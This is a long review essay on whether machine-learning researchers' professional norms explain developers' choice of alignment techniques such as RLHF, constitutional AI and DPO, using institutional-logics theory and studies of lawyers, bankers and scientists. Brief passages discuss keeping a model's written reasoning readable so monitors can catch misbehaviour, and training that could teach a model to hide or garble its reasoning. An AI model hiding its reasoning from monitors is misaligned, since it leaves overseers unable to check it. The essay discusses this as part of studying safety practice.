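# Professional identity among machine-learning researchers and the choice of alignment techniques

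## The question and the terms it uses

Companies that train large AI models need them to behave as intended, such as by answering the question a user asked, refusing to help build a weapon, and not inventing facts. Alignment techniques are the methods companies use to make models behave this way or to check whether they do. Machine-learning researchers devise and apply most of these techniques. They work in universities, large companies and startups, and many move between the three. Sociologists of work explain how such people behave by arguing that members of an occupation carry its norms from one employer to the next. Professional identity here means researchers' sense of what kind of worker they are and what good work in their field requires. If the sociologists' explanation holds for machine-learning researchers, their professional identity may help explain which alignment techniques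 a company uses.

The explanation is worth testing because developers (the companies that train large models, also called labs) differ much more in their safety policies than in their techniques. A safety policy is a developer's published protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and limiting those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese one now known as Z.ai, agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a policy, but METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed none from either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026, records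 no published policy at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model with constitutional AI, a technique researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses that name and cites the Anthropic paper. The company released its safety policy two years later, on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

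The overlap goes well beyond one company. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He found that all five companies trained their models on judgements of which answers are better, and pursued roughly the same three aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Those aims go back to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Researchers at OpenAI, a competitor, adopted a similar framework a year later for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

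The published safety policies also came too late to explain the original choice of technique. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic described training their models on human preferences, but according to METR, companies only began publishing safety policies in September 2023. A developer may have had unpublished rules before then, and a later policy can still affect whether it keeps a technique or adds another.

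Shared professional norms may explain why researchers choose particular alignment techniques. The techniques may also be inexpensive, effective and free to copy from published papers, or managers and lawmakers may demand them. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a great variety of developers will adopt an alignment method only if it adds little to training cost and reduces performance only slightly (a low "alignment tax"), and if AI researchers understand the risk well.

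### The techniques

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. At that stage it is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush but then goes on to executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers correct this in post-training, which is everything they do to the model after the first stage. Most alignment techniques are part of post-training.

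Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, from which it learns the format of a reply and basic instruction-following.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of answers. Workers see several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

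In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model makes the comparisons instead of people. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, developers write a list of principles and a model ranks answers against them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) identifies that ranking step as the main technical difference from RLHF. Zhang (2025) describes an earlier stage in *Constitution or Collapse?*, where the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions.

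Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Zhang replicated constitutional AI on a small Meta model and chose DPO for the second stage because it took much less effort. Preference training refers to RLHF, RLAIF and DPO, which all depend on judgements of which answer is better.

Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train the model on examples of reasoning through written safety rules. A model generates these examples, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand.

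Two further techniques are mainly ways of checking a model. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to work out what it has learned and why it gives a particular answer. Other researchers try to keep a model's written reasoning readable by avoiding training that would teach it to hide or garble its intermediate steps, so that a person or a monitoring program can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly distinguishes "forward alignment", which is training a model to be aligned, from "backward alignment", which is gathering evidence about whether it is aligned and governing it accordingly. Some experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel doubt how much checking is worth, arguing that "detection is not prevention". But the two techniques are useful for studying researchers' motives because a developer could neglect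 both and still sell a model that follows instructions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's mathematics or code is correct, is a large part of post-training today. The definition here excludes it because developers use it mainly to raise performance.

The table compares techniques with safety policies for seven of the nine developers in the index. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave the grades, which cover only safety frameworks. The information on techniques comes from Chalkidis and, for DeepSeek, from its own technical report. Most of the documents on techniques date from 2022 to 2024, so the two columns do not cover the same period.

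| Developer | Safety framework grade, mid-2026 | Preference training on record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | RLHF and constitutional AI |
| OpenAI | C+ | RLHF |
| Google DeepMind | C | RLHF |
| Meta | C− | RLHF |
| Alibaba | D− (no published policy) | DPO, partly with a reward model to pick the pairs |
| DeepSeek | F (no published policy until December 2026) | Constitutional AI, with the model voting on answers |
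| Mistral | F (panel urged it to publish a full policy) | DPO |

The Mistral entry is based on one sentence in the company's paper on its Mixtral model. Chalkidis left Mistral out of his main comparison because the company's documents contain so little on the subject.

### Three kinds of document

Much of the public evidence comes from documents that developers write about themselves. Their safety policies chiefly cover severe risks and the conditions for release, and DeepSeek's is typical. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and sorts it into one of three tiers. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model in the highest tier, the numbers needed to run it, only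 with documented evidence of a safety margin. Many training methods could satisfy such a rule, so a safety policy may not show which one a developer chose.

A behaviour specification is a published description of how a model should act, such as what it should refuse or whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are the main examples. A behaviour specification can be much more closely tied to the choice of technique than a safety policy is, because constitutional AI uses the written principles in training. The Future of Life Institute scores safety policies in their own category and behaviour specifications under information sharing.

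Developers write a technical report to describe how they built a particular model, and a system card to describe mainly how they tested it and what risks they found. Developers who disclose their alignment techniques usually do so in these documents, but they have been disclosing less. Chalkidis took most of his information from papers from 2022 and 2023, and found that developers fill the newer documents with benchmark results and new capabilities. So outsiders know more about how OpenAI gathered and used preferences for InstructGPT than for GPT-5.

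### An occupation without a licence

A professional identity belongs to an individual, and an occupational community sustains it. Such a community consists of people who do the same work, draw identity from it and judge one another by shared standards, regardless of who employs them. Credentialing is how an occupation marks who is competent.

A hospital doctor has all of this in a strong form. She holds a licence, and a regulator can strike her off the register for bad practice even if the hospital is happy with her. If a manager presses her to do something the profession forbids, she can point to an authority outside the hospital, and she has reason to refuse because she could lose her livelihood by complying. A machine-learning researcher has no such licence, so although an employer can dismiss him, reviewers can reject his papers and former colleagues can decline to recommend him, no professional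 body can stop him from training models.

The field has informal marks of competence instead of a licence. One is publication at a top AI conference, which Baobao Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues (2021) used to select people for their survey of the occupation in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*; 524 took part. Another is a fellowship such as the MATS programme, which trains newcomers to alignment research and has supported several hundred people since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026). That paper also aimed to count capable machine-learning researchers at IT consultancies. Because there is no register like the one for doctors, the count had to start from LinkedIn résumés, with a work trial lasting several days to check whether people had the skills.

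The occupation's norms can still be strong, since reputation can discipline people severely in a small field where everyone reads the same papers. But these norms have to work through reputation, hiring and habit, which are harder to observe than a disciplinary hearing. They are also harder to separate from the influence of employers, who often pay for conference travel and decide which results their researchers may publish.

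### What would count as an answer

"Adopting" a technique can mean three things. Researchers may publish on it, as Xue Zhang did with constitutional AI while in a university department that sold no product. A company may try it internally, which outsiders seldom learn about, especially if the trial fails. Or a company may use it in a model it releases, as DeepSeek did with V3. Professional norms probably have the most influence on publication, because other researchers read and judge the work. Releasing a model also involves budgets, deadlines, managers and lawyers. Evidence that researchers' backgrounds predict what they write about is therefore weak evidence about which techniques their employers use in released models.

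Researchers' backgrounds "explain" adoption beyond the safety policies if they carry information about which techniques a developer uses that its policy lacks. Suppose someone guesses each developer's techniques from its safety policy, then guesses again after learning where its researchers trained, what they have published, and whom they worked with before. The backgrounds carry such information if the second guesses are more accurate across many developers.

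All seven developers in the table use some form of preference training, so a guess of "yes" is right every time, and knowing the policy or the staff list cannot improve on it. One would expect this uniformity equally from a shared profession and from a single method that worked best for the money. The informative cases are those where developers differ in which variant they chose, how early they adopted it, or how much they spend on interpretability.

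Even if researchers' backgrounds predicted which technique a company uses, that would not show why the company chose it. A company that has already settled on DPO will hire people who know DPO, so its staff list will predict its technique perfectly even if no professional norm influenced the choice. Background is also an imperfect stand-in for identity, since two people with the same doctorate and former employer may disagree about what good work in their field requires.

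A literature search found no study that measures professional identity among machine-learning researchers and compares it with the alignment techniques their employers adopt. The closest studies each cover only one of the two. Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that researchers placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. This hints at loyalties beyond their employers, but the finding concerns governance, not training methods. Chalkidis examines alignment methods but not researchers' identities. He infers that development teams most likely chose the aims of alignment on their company's behalf, partly by following the existing literature, but for half of the model families he found no explicit statement of who decided.

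Where researchers did address the matter, their wording fits both readings. The InstructGPT team wrote that they had aligned the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to OpenAI's. There is only indirect evidence of how much of that preference came from the occupation and how much from the employer. It consists of documents, the histories of particular methods, career records, surveys, and what people inside the companies have told interviewers or argued about in public.

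## What the professional-logic account predicts and how to test it

Almost any document from an AI developer is equally consistent with researchers following their occupation's norms and with researchers following their employer. Choosing between these explanations requires working out beforehand what each implies about who uses which method and when. For the professional explanation, that work starts with the sociological theory behind it.

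### Institutional logics

An institutional logic is a shared set of assumptions, values and practices that people use to judge what counts as reasonable action in a part of social life. Thornton and Ocasio (2008), in *Institutional Logics*, trace the term to Robert Alford and Roger Friedland, who introduced it in 1985 and developed it in a 1991 essay. Friedland and Alford argued that a modern society contains several major institutions, each with a central logic from which people draw goals, a vocabulary for justifying themselves and a sense of who they are. Because the logics conflict, people can use one against another. Friedland and Alford rejected explanations that start from individuals pursuing their own interests and explanations in which social structure determines what people do.

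The 1991 list consisted of the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the nuclear family and Christianity. It left out the professions and the corporation, which an explanation of AI developers could hardly do without. In 2004, Patricia Thornton added them, widened Christianity to religion in general, and removed democracy, which can be a feature of several institutions. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2012), in *Defining the Interinstitutional System*, then added community, making seven "institutional orders": family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation.

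Thornton and Ocasio defined logics in 1999 as "the socially constructed, historical patterns of material practices, assumptions, values, beliefs, and rules" through which people make a living, organise their time and give meaning to their lives. The definition covers practices as well as beliefs, so a habitual way of training models can be part of a logic. They studied American college publishers between 1958 and 1990 and found that the factors that determined a change of chief executive shifted as a market logic replaced an editorial one.

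Three of the seven orders matter most inside an AI developer. The table compares them on six of the nine features that Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury use.

| | Profession | Corporation | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root metaphor | Network of relationships | Hierarchy | Transaction |
| Source of legitimacy | Personal expertise | Market position of the firm | Share price |
| Source of authority | Professional association | Board of directors and top management | Shareholder activism |
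| Source of identity | Quality of craft, personal reputation | Bureaucratic role | Faceless |
| Basis of norms | Membership of an association | Employment in the firm | Self-interest |
| Basis of attention | Status in the profession | Status in the hierarchy | Status in the market |

Suppose a team has to choose between RLHF and DPO. Under a professional logic, team members would care what researchers they respect would think of the choice. Under a corporate logic, they would use whichever method their department head had approved and the company's software already supported. Under a market logic, they would pick the method that gave the better model for the money.

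The professional and corporate columns also differ on who or what holds expertise. In *Defining the Interinstitutional System*, Thornton and her co-authors describe a professional as holding expertise personally and passing it on through her own network, while peers watch one another's conduct through outside associations and codes of ethics. In a corporation, the routines and hierarchy hold the expertise, and managers control the employee. It follows that a departing researcher takes her methods with her only in the professional case.

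The columns are ideal types, Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified models, and any real company will mix them. Thornton and Ocasio use ideal types for comparison, and repeat an example that Richard Swedberg took from Weber. A woodcutter swinging an axe may be earning a wage, providing for a household or enjoying some exercise, and the swing looks the same in each case. Similarly, a company's use of DPO does not by itself show which logic is behind it. Identifying the logic requires knowing the reasons people gave, the order of events, or what people did when two logics conflicted.

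A logic influences a person largely through identification. According to Thornton et al. (2012), in *Dynamics of Organizational Practices and Identities*, logics guide how to act in a situation, whereas identity concerns who we are. Thornton and Ocasio argue that people who identify with a group tend to cooperate with it, follow its norms and defend its interests against rivals. They do not assume that people absorb these norms deeply or always obey them. Someone may identify with both interpretability researchers and Anthropic, and follow one group one day and the other the next. A single researcher's refusal or agreement to drop a method to please a manager is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory, respectively.

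Machine-learning researchers fit the professional column imperfectly because they have no licensing body. The community column may suit them better, since authority there comes from commitment to the group's values and norms come from belonging to the group. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury mention occupational groups, alongside open-source programmers, when they argue for treating community as a separate order. The label makes little difference here, because in both columns the norms come from outside the employer, but it does affect how strong we should expect those norms to be.

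There is also reason to expect professional logic to lose to market logic. *The Institutional Logics Perspective* (Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury, 2015) reviews the literature and finds that market logic has spread into many areas that professions once controlled, including parts of health care and finance. If market logic can gain ground among doctors, machine-learning researchers should find it even harder to resist, because their occupation has no licence.

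### How norms get from one employer to another

The theory of logics explains why researchers might have norms of their own, but those norms also have to survive a change of job. One reason they might is that researchers may belong to an occupational community, whose members have a source of approval outside their current employer (Van Maanen and Barley, *Occupational Communities*, working paper 1982, book chapter 1984). Such communities can exist inside strict hierarchies. *Identity work and control in occupational communities* (Van Maanen, 2010) uses the example of American street police, who work in large organisations run on quasi-military lines.

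An occupational community explains why a researcher might keep her methods, but not why whole companies would come to resemble each other. The professional account borrows that explanation from Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, whose article began with an observation on campus. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see colourfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell argued that once organisations form a recognisable field, rational attempts to change them make them more alike. They called this isomorphism and described three processes that produce it.

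Coercive isomorphism comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organisations that are unsure of their goals or technology copy others that seem to be doing well. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who trained together approach problems in similar ways wherever they work, and companies that hire from one another end up with similar staff.

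Coercion, imitation and shared professional background could each have made alignment techniques similar. A law could have required a method, a company could have copied InstructGPT because it worked for OpenAI, or people from the same few research groups could have taken jobs at every developer. Imitation is an especially serious alternative to the professional account because developers are unsure both what an aligned model should do and how to get one. DiMaggio and Powell would expect copying under those conditions.

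Normative isomorphism depends on people changing employers. If nobody did, a community's norms could reach a company only through new graduates and published papers. The frequent movement of researchers between universities, large labs and startups is therefore consistent with the professional account, which would be weaker without it. Evidence that researchers promptly adopt whatever methods a new employer uses would damage the account. Mobility can also make the account harder to test, because after enough exchange of staff, all developers may use the same methods, leaving no differences to explain.

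Thornton and colleagues describe the study of institutional logics as partly a reaction against the many studies of isomorphism, which focused on sameness when they wanted to explain variety. Researchers who combine the two theories can explain any result, because they can attribute similarities between developers to isomorphism and differences to competing logics. They can avoid this by stating in advance which developers they expect to resemble each other.

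### Four predictions and their rivals

The professional account competes with at least four others. In the policy explanation, developers choose techniques to satisfy their own safety policies. In the market explanation, they choose based on cost, performance and competitive position. In the corporate explanation, managers decide and employees carry out the decision. In the legal explanation, developers respond to legislation or fear of liability. The table compares four predictions of the professional account with what we would expect if another explanation were right.

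| Professional | Policy | Market | Corporate | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers keep their methods after changing employer (carry-over) | They switch to methods that fit the new employer's policy | They switch when a better or cheaper method appears, whether or not they have moved | They take up the new employer's house method | They switch if they move to a jurisdiction with different rules |
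| Developers that hire from the same community use similar methods | Developers with similar policies do | Developers with similar budgets and products do | Developers with similar management do | Developers under the same laws do |
| Researchers resist methods that break the community's norms | They resist what the policy forbids | They stop resisting when the gain is large enough | They complain to a manager and accept the answer | Lawyers resist, where liability is likely |
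| People with more standing in the field have more say | People to whom the policy gives responsibility do | People whose methods win on cost and performance do | People of higher rank do | Legal and compliance staff do |

Carry-over is the easiest of these to observe but also the easiest to misread, because the market explanation predicts it too, from skill alone. A researcher who has spent three years on reward models can build another one quickly, so her new employer saves money by letting her. Norms become a more plausible cause when she keeps using a method even though the company offers her time to learn a cheaper one, or when the method brings the company little revenue.

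Similarity between developers counts as evidence only if the hiring came before the method. A method can also spread without any hiring, as constitutional AI may have reached DeepSeek through Anthropic's paper alone. Better evidence would come from details that papers tend to omit, such as how a team instructs the people who compare answers, or when it discards a batch of comparisons. If two companies share these habits and employ people who used to work together, imitation of published work is less likely to explain the similarity.

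Resistance distinguishes the explanations most clearly, because it occurs when the occupation's norms conflict with the employer's wishes. Suppose a manager proposes to train a model so that its written reasoning always looks tidy. Users like the result, the safety policy doesn't cover it and no law prohibits it. Only the professional account gives a clear reason to expect researchers who value readable reasoning to object. An objection that loses them a bonus, a promotion or a job is much better evidence than a disapproving post online. Silence is harder to interpret, because researchers may have no objection, or the manager may have foreseen one and never made the proposal.

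The prediction about standing follows from Thornton and Ocasio's treatment of power. They argue that people compete for status everywhere, but that the prevailing logic sets the rules for winning it. In a company with a strong professional logic, citations and the respect of peers should count in an argument about methods. Companies also promote well-known researchers, so standing and rank usually go together, and either could explain most decisions. A useful test needs a case where the two differ, such as when an admired researcher with no staff disagrees with a vice-president who has never published.

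### Following researchers who move

Carry-over lends itself to measurement, and economists already have a method for a similar problem. Some companies pay high wages. They may pay everyone generously, or they may employ people who would earn a lot anywhere. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis separated the two possibilities in 1999 by using French records that followed workers from one firm to another. In its simplest form their model is:

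y = person effect + employer effect + error

Here y is the outcome for one person in one year. The person effect stays with someone who changes employers, the employer effect is the same for everyone at the company, and the error covers everything else. The equation can separate the two effects only if some people change employers. Someone who never moves always appears with the same employer, so any split between the two effects fits their data equally well.

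In an invented example, Ana works at a company called Alder and Ben at one called Birch, and then they swap jobs. Let y be the percentage of a researcher's projects in a year that use interpretability.

| | At Alder | At Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 (before the swap) | 60 (after) |
| Ben | 30 (after) | 20 (before the swap) |

Before the swap, Ana's figure is 50 points higher than Ben's, and an outsider cannot tell whether the gap comes from the people or their employers. When they swap, Ana's figure falls by 10 points and Ben's rises by 10, so working at Alder rather than Birch adds 10 points. At either company, Ana's figure would be 40 points higher than Ben's. The original gap therefore consists of a 40-point difference between the people and a 10-point difference between the employers, which is the pattern expected with carry-over.

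If Ana's figure instead falls to 30 at Birch and Ben's rises to 60 at Alder, the employers account for 40 points and the people for 10. Both researchers have then largely adopted the practice of the company they joined, as the corporate explanation predicts.

The results may also fail to fit the equation. If Ana falls only to 60 while Ben rises to 50, Alder's effect appears to be 10 points for Ana and 30 for Ben. The difference could be chance, or it could be that Ana is famous enough to work as she likes and Ben is not, which would support the prediction about standing. The simple equation has no term for an employer that influences some people more than others, so the discrepancy would count as error.

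A large person effect is not by itself evidence of the profession's influence. Ana's 40-point lead over Ben could reflect personal taste. Schneiberg and Clemens note in their survey of research designs for institutional theory that its adherents attribute behaviour to context or higher-order factors, not to individual characteristics. Testing for the profession's influence therefore requires splitting the person effect further, into a part shared by people from the same community and a part peculiar to each person.

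If Birch's employer effect is set to zero in the invented example, Ana's person effect is 60 and Ben's is 20, a difference of 40 points. Suppose researchers who trained in Ana's old group average 55 on the same scale, and those who trained in Ben's average 25. Then 30 of the 40 points are a difference between the groups, and the other 10 are individual. The 30 points would still combine norms with skills, because a research group teaches both. Career records cannot separate norms from skills, but asking researchers why they chose a method might.

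### Why career records will not settle it

Researchers choose where to work, and many will choose a company that already uses their methods. The mover design can handle some of this. If Ana prefers companies that do a lot of interpretability, the employer effect will account for how much they do. The design fails when a company changes course just as she arrives. Suppose Birch was setting up an interpretability team that year and hired Ana to join it, and that this plan alone added 30 points to her figure. Without the plan, she would have fallen from 70 to 30, exactly as in the version where the employer explains nearly everything. The equation would wrongly attribute those 30 points to Ana. Moves that researchers did not choose, such as those after a startup closes, are more reliable evidence, as are moves to employers whose practice had been steady for some time.

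Testing is also difficult because most researchers do not decide how their company trains its models. At a developer with 400 researchers, six might choose the post-training methods for each release. The other 394 could bring their old habits to their own experiments and papers without affecting the product, while one new arrival among the six could change it completely. An average over all 400 would hide this difference, and a technical report's long author list does not identify the six. For released models, a test should follow the careers of the few people with authority over training.

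There are too few companies to test the account by comparing them instead of individuals. A regression on the twelve companies on METR's list, with a constant and one variable each for professional background, policy, market position, management and law, would estimate six numbers from twelve observations. A single unusual company could reverse the result. The companies are also not independent, since they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

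### Reading the logic of a decision

With so few companies, it makes sense to look at many decisions inside each one. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a way to do this. It applies the theory of institutional logics directly to alignment and breaks each group of techniques down into the choices an organisation must make to use it. For preference training, these include whether crowdworkers or an AI model should compare the answers, what guidelines to give them and how to resolve disagreements. Two developers that both use RLHF can differ on every one of these choices, so there is still variation to explain.

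Their framework has five components, each with instructions for an analyst:

1. Identify the main and secondary logics that guide the organisation's alignment decisions.
2. Work out how those logics relate to each other.
3. Assess how the finished system may disturb another field, such as higher education, that runs on different logics.
4. Assess how outside pressures, from regulators or affected groups for example, enter the organisation's own decisions.
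5. Trace which social harms may follow.

The first, second and fourth bear on why a developer chose a technique. The others concern the consequences.

Sarkar and Faik take three ways of identifying a logic from earlier work by Trish Reay and Candace Jones. In pattern matching, the analyst describes in advance how a decision would look under each logic, much as the table above does for professions, corporations and markets, and then finds the closest fit. In pattern deduction, she counts words and phrases in documents. Their examples are "return on investment" for corporate logic, "fairness metrics" for professional logic and "value for money" for market logic. In pattern induction, she starts without categories and builds them from interviews and observation.

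Counting words takes the least effort of these methods and is the least reliable for AI developers, whose public documents are partly advertising. A company can write at length about scientific standards while choosing its methods on cost. Sarkar and Faik address this possibility in the second component by distinguishing a hybrid logic from a hijacked one. In a hybrid, both logics affect what the organisation does, whereas in a hijacked relationship the organisation uses the language of a secondary logic to persuade people but still makes decisions by its main one.

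To tell them apart, the analyst first sets aside decisions in which the secondary logic could not have applied, either because a rule excluded it or because it would make no sense, as with public consultation on the numerical settings of a training run. For the remaining decisions, she asks whether the secondary logic lasts, whether it affects core activities such as evaluation and accountability, and whether the organisation has a credible way to resolve conflicts between the logics.

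An interpretability team would make a good test case. The professional logic behind it looks genuine if the company keeps the team through a bad year, delays a release because of what the team finds, and has a known procedure for handling disagreements between the team and product managers. If the team appears mainly in blog posts around launches, the logic looks hijacked. The test cannot show where a genuine norm came from. Sarkar and Faik study organisations' decisions and leave to future work how logics shape individuals' reasoning, so an analyst could find a strong professional logic at a company without learning whether any researcher brought it from a previous job.

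They also have not tried the framework on a real developer. Their only case is a hypothetical public university that buys an AI tutoring system from an outside vendor. They conclude that professional and market logics guide the deployment and that the two form a hybrid. That conclusion seems generous, because the same facts would fit a hijacked logic about as well. Their evidence that the relationship lasts is the vendor's long-term contract, which shows that the purchase will last but reveals little about teaching standards. Their evidence of integration is that market pressure drove the deployment and that the university's internal plans mention savings on graduate student labour. Two analysts applying the test to a real AI company could easily disagree, so they would need to agree on what counts as integration before reading the documents.

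## Studies of other occupations

College presidents are a good group in which to look for carry-over because they change employers and have the power to change what the new employer does. American liberal arts colleges traditionally offered a general education in subjects such as literature and philosophy. In the 1970s and 1980s, some made the controversial decision to add professional programmes, which prepare students for a particular line of work. Kraatz and Moore (2002), in *Executive migration and institutional change*, found that colleges were more likely to add these programmes under presidents who had recently come from colleges that had them, or from lower-status colleges.

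Skill could explain the first of these results, since a president who has already run a college that offers a business degree knows how to set up such a program. Skill is a less obvious explanation for the result about presidents from lower-status colleges, who may have cared less about the liberal arts ideal. Kraatz and Moore allow for both explanations, since they describe incoming leaders as bringing different skills and understandings as well as different assumptions and values.

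The result is harder to interpret because the colleges' trustees appoint the president, and a board that had already decided to add a nursing programme might well look for someone who had run one. Birch created the same problem in the invented example when it hired Ana to join a team it was already planning.

The presidents also seem to have brought the practices of their previous employers rather than the norms of their occupation. If all college presidents had followed one set of professional norms, it would not have mattered which college they came from. Similarly, if a researcher left Anthropic and introduced constitutional AI at her next company, her colleagues might reasonably call it Anthropic's method rather than the profession's.

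### Boston and New York

Lounsbury (2007), in *A tale of two cities*, compared places instead of careers. Mutual funds, which pool and invest savers' money, had two American centres with different traditions. Boston funds followed a trustee logic, in which a manager's job is to look after other people's wealth with care. New York funds followed a performance logic. Thornton et al. contrast trusteeship with a "speculative ideology". Lounsbury found that the two logics led funds to contract differently with independent money management firms. Marquis and Lounsbury (2007), in *Vive La Resistance*, add that Boston funds resisted New York's efforts to push aggressive growth.

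As the use of outside managers spread among funds, the two traditions influenced how funds used them. A count of the funds with outside managers would have missed this influence. A count of the developers that use RLHF could likewise miss the influence of researchers' backgrounds on how developers use it.

A fund's city is a crude measure of its managers' background. Boston managers might have been cautious because of their training or because their clients were more cautious. Separating the two explanations would require studying managers who moved between the cities, and Lounsbury's comparison did not follow individual careers.

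### Lawyers who resist and lawyers who borrow

There is more direct evidence that professionals resist changes that go against their norms. *Handling Resistance to Change When Societal and Workplace Logics Conflict* (Malhotra, Zietsma and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which community bankers resisted national banking, prominent doctors resisted integrative medicine, and symphony musicians resisted commercial pressure on their art. The paper's own case is more surprising because the people who resisted the change had asked for it.

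Malhotra and colleagues followed elite British law firms from 2006 to 2018. Associates, the junior lawyers at these firms, traditionally had to make partner or leave. In anonymous surveys, associates said they wanted better work-life balance, so the firms created a post called "counsel" as an alternative to partnership. Many partners objected, and so did associates. Admitting to family concerns was not respectable inside the firms, and everyone saw the new post as a concession to those concerns.

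This is strong evidence that workplace norms can override what people privately want. Malhotra and colleagues explain it with a distinction from Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury. A logic may be available to someone, meaning she knows it from some part of her life, but not come to mind at work. Even if it does, she may not think it proper to act on. An associate with small children knows how to reason as a parent but doesn't do it in front of a partner. She may also be protecting her career, since showing interest in the counsel post could suggest that she had given up on partnership. Both the norm and the career incentive encouraged resistance, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

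The firms eventually won people over. The managers and human resources directors behind the change answered objections in terms that lawyers already accepted. Human resources directors told the researchers that they tried to "look and sound like a senior lawyer". Managers can therefore get what they want even where a professional logic is strong, provided they learn to argue for it in the profession's language.

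*Logics in Action* (McPherson and Sauder, 2013) reports on 15 months of observation in an American drug court, where a judge, lawyers, probation officers and treatment staff decide together what to do with offenders who use drugs. They borrowed arguments from each other's professions as the case required, although the theory would predict that each would argue from their own profession's logic. For example, a counsellor who wanted a client to take treatment seriously might argue for punishment, and a prosecutor might argue for rehabilitation. McPherson and Sauder conclude that this borrowing helped the staff reach consensus and get through the court's work.

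Staff do not behave this way in every drug court. Some courts leave treatment to the counsellors and punishment to the judge, and settle disagreements by rank. Malhotra and colleagues place McPherson and Sauder's findings at one extreme of the literature, and say that most studies find people much less free to adopt and drop logics.

Researchers' vocabulary is also unreliable evidence of their motives because they may borrow the language of the people they want to persuade. An interpretability researcher who tells her vice-president that her team's tools will reduce embarrassing failures after launch may believe that commercial argument, or she may care about understanding models and use the argument because she thinks it will persuade an executive.

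### A bank that avoided experience

Employers can also choose how much professional background their recruits bring. Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared two Bolivian pioneers of commercial microfinance, Banco Solidario and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Commercial microfinance means making small loans to poor people while earning enough to stay in business. Both organisations needed staff who could combine the habits of a banker with those of a development worker, and hardly any such people existed.

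Banco Solidario hired from both backgrounds and hoped the two groups would learn from each other, but they fell into conflict. Los Andes mostly hired new graduates with little work experience, trained them itself, and had much less trouble. Battilana and Dorado conclude that hiring and socialisation (teaching newcomers how the organisation does things) were the crucial early ways to create a common identity that balanced the two logics.

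The comparison counts against a simple version of the professional account, in which companies take on whatever norms their staff bring, because Los Andes chose people who had few. But its policy made sense only because professional habits are hard to change, as Banco Solidario's conflicts illustrate. The comparison covers only two organisations in one country, and other differences between them could also have contributed to the result.

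An AI developer would find the Los Andes policy hard to copy. A new graduate could learn to assess small loans on the job, but someone hired to design a training method has usually spent years in a research group, learning what counts as a good experiment. A company could still hire people from physics or software engineering and teach them its own methods. If they came to choose the same techniques as colleagues with machine-learning doctorates, the employer's influence would be a more likely explanation than doctoral training.

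### Scientists in companies

Machine-learning researchers resemble scientists in industry more than they resemble lawyers or bankers. They train at universities, where recognition comes from publishing, and many then work for companies that may prefer secrecy. Sauermann and Stephan (2011) measured how much the two settings differ in *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science*, a working paper published in 2013 as *Conflicting Logics?*. They selected 5,018 life and physical scientists with doctorates who were active in research from a 2003 survey by the US National Science Foundation. About 36% worked in companies and the rest in universities or medical schools. The figures below are not adjusted for other differences between the groups.

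| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Work mainly on basic research | About two thirds | Under 10% |
| Very satisfied with their independence | 78% | 51% |
| Call independence very important | 81% | 61% |
| Call pay very important | 37% | 47% |
| Published at least once in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Applied for at least one patent in five years | 16% | 50% |

Companies also paid about $25,000 a year more. The gaps are real but smaller than the idea of two conflicting worlds suggests. Most company scientists published, and most cared a great deal about independence.

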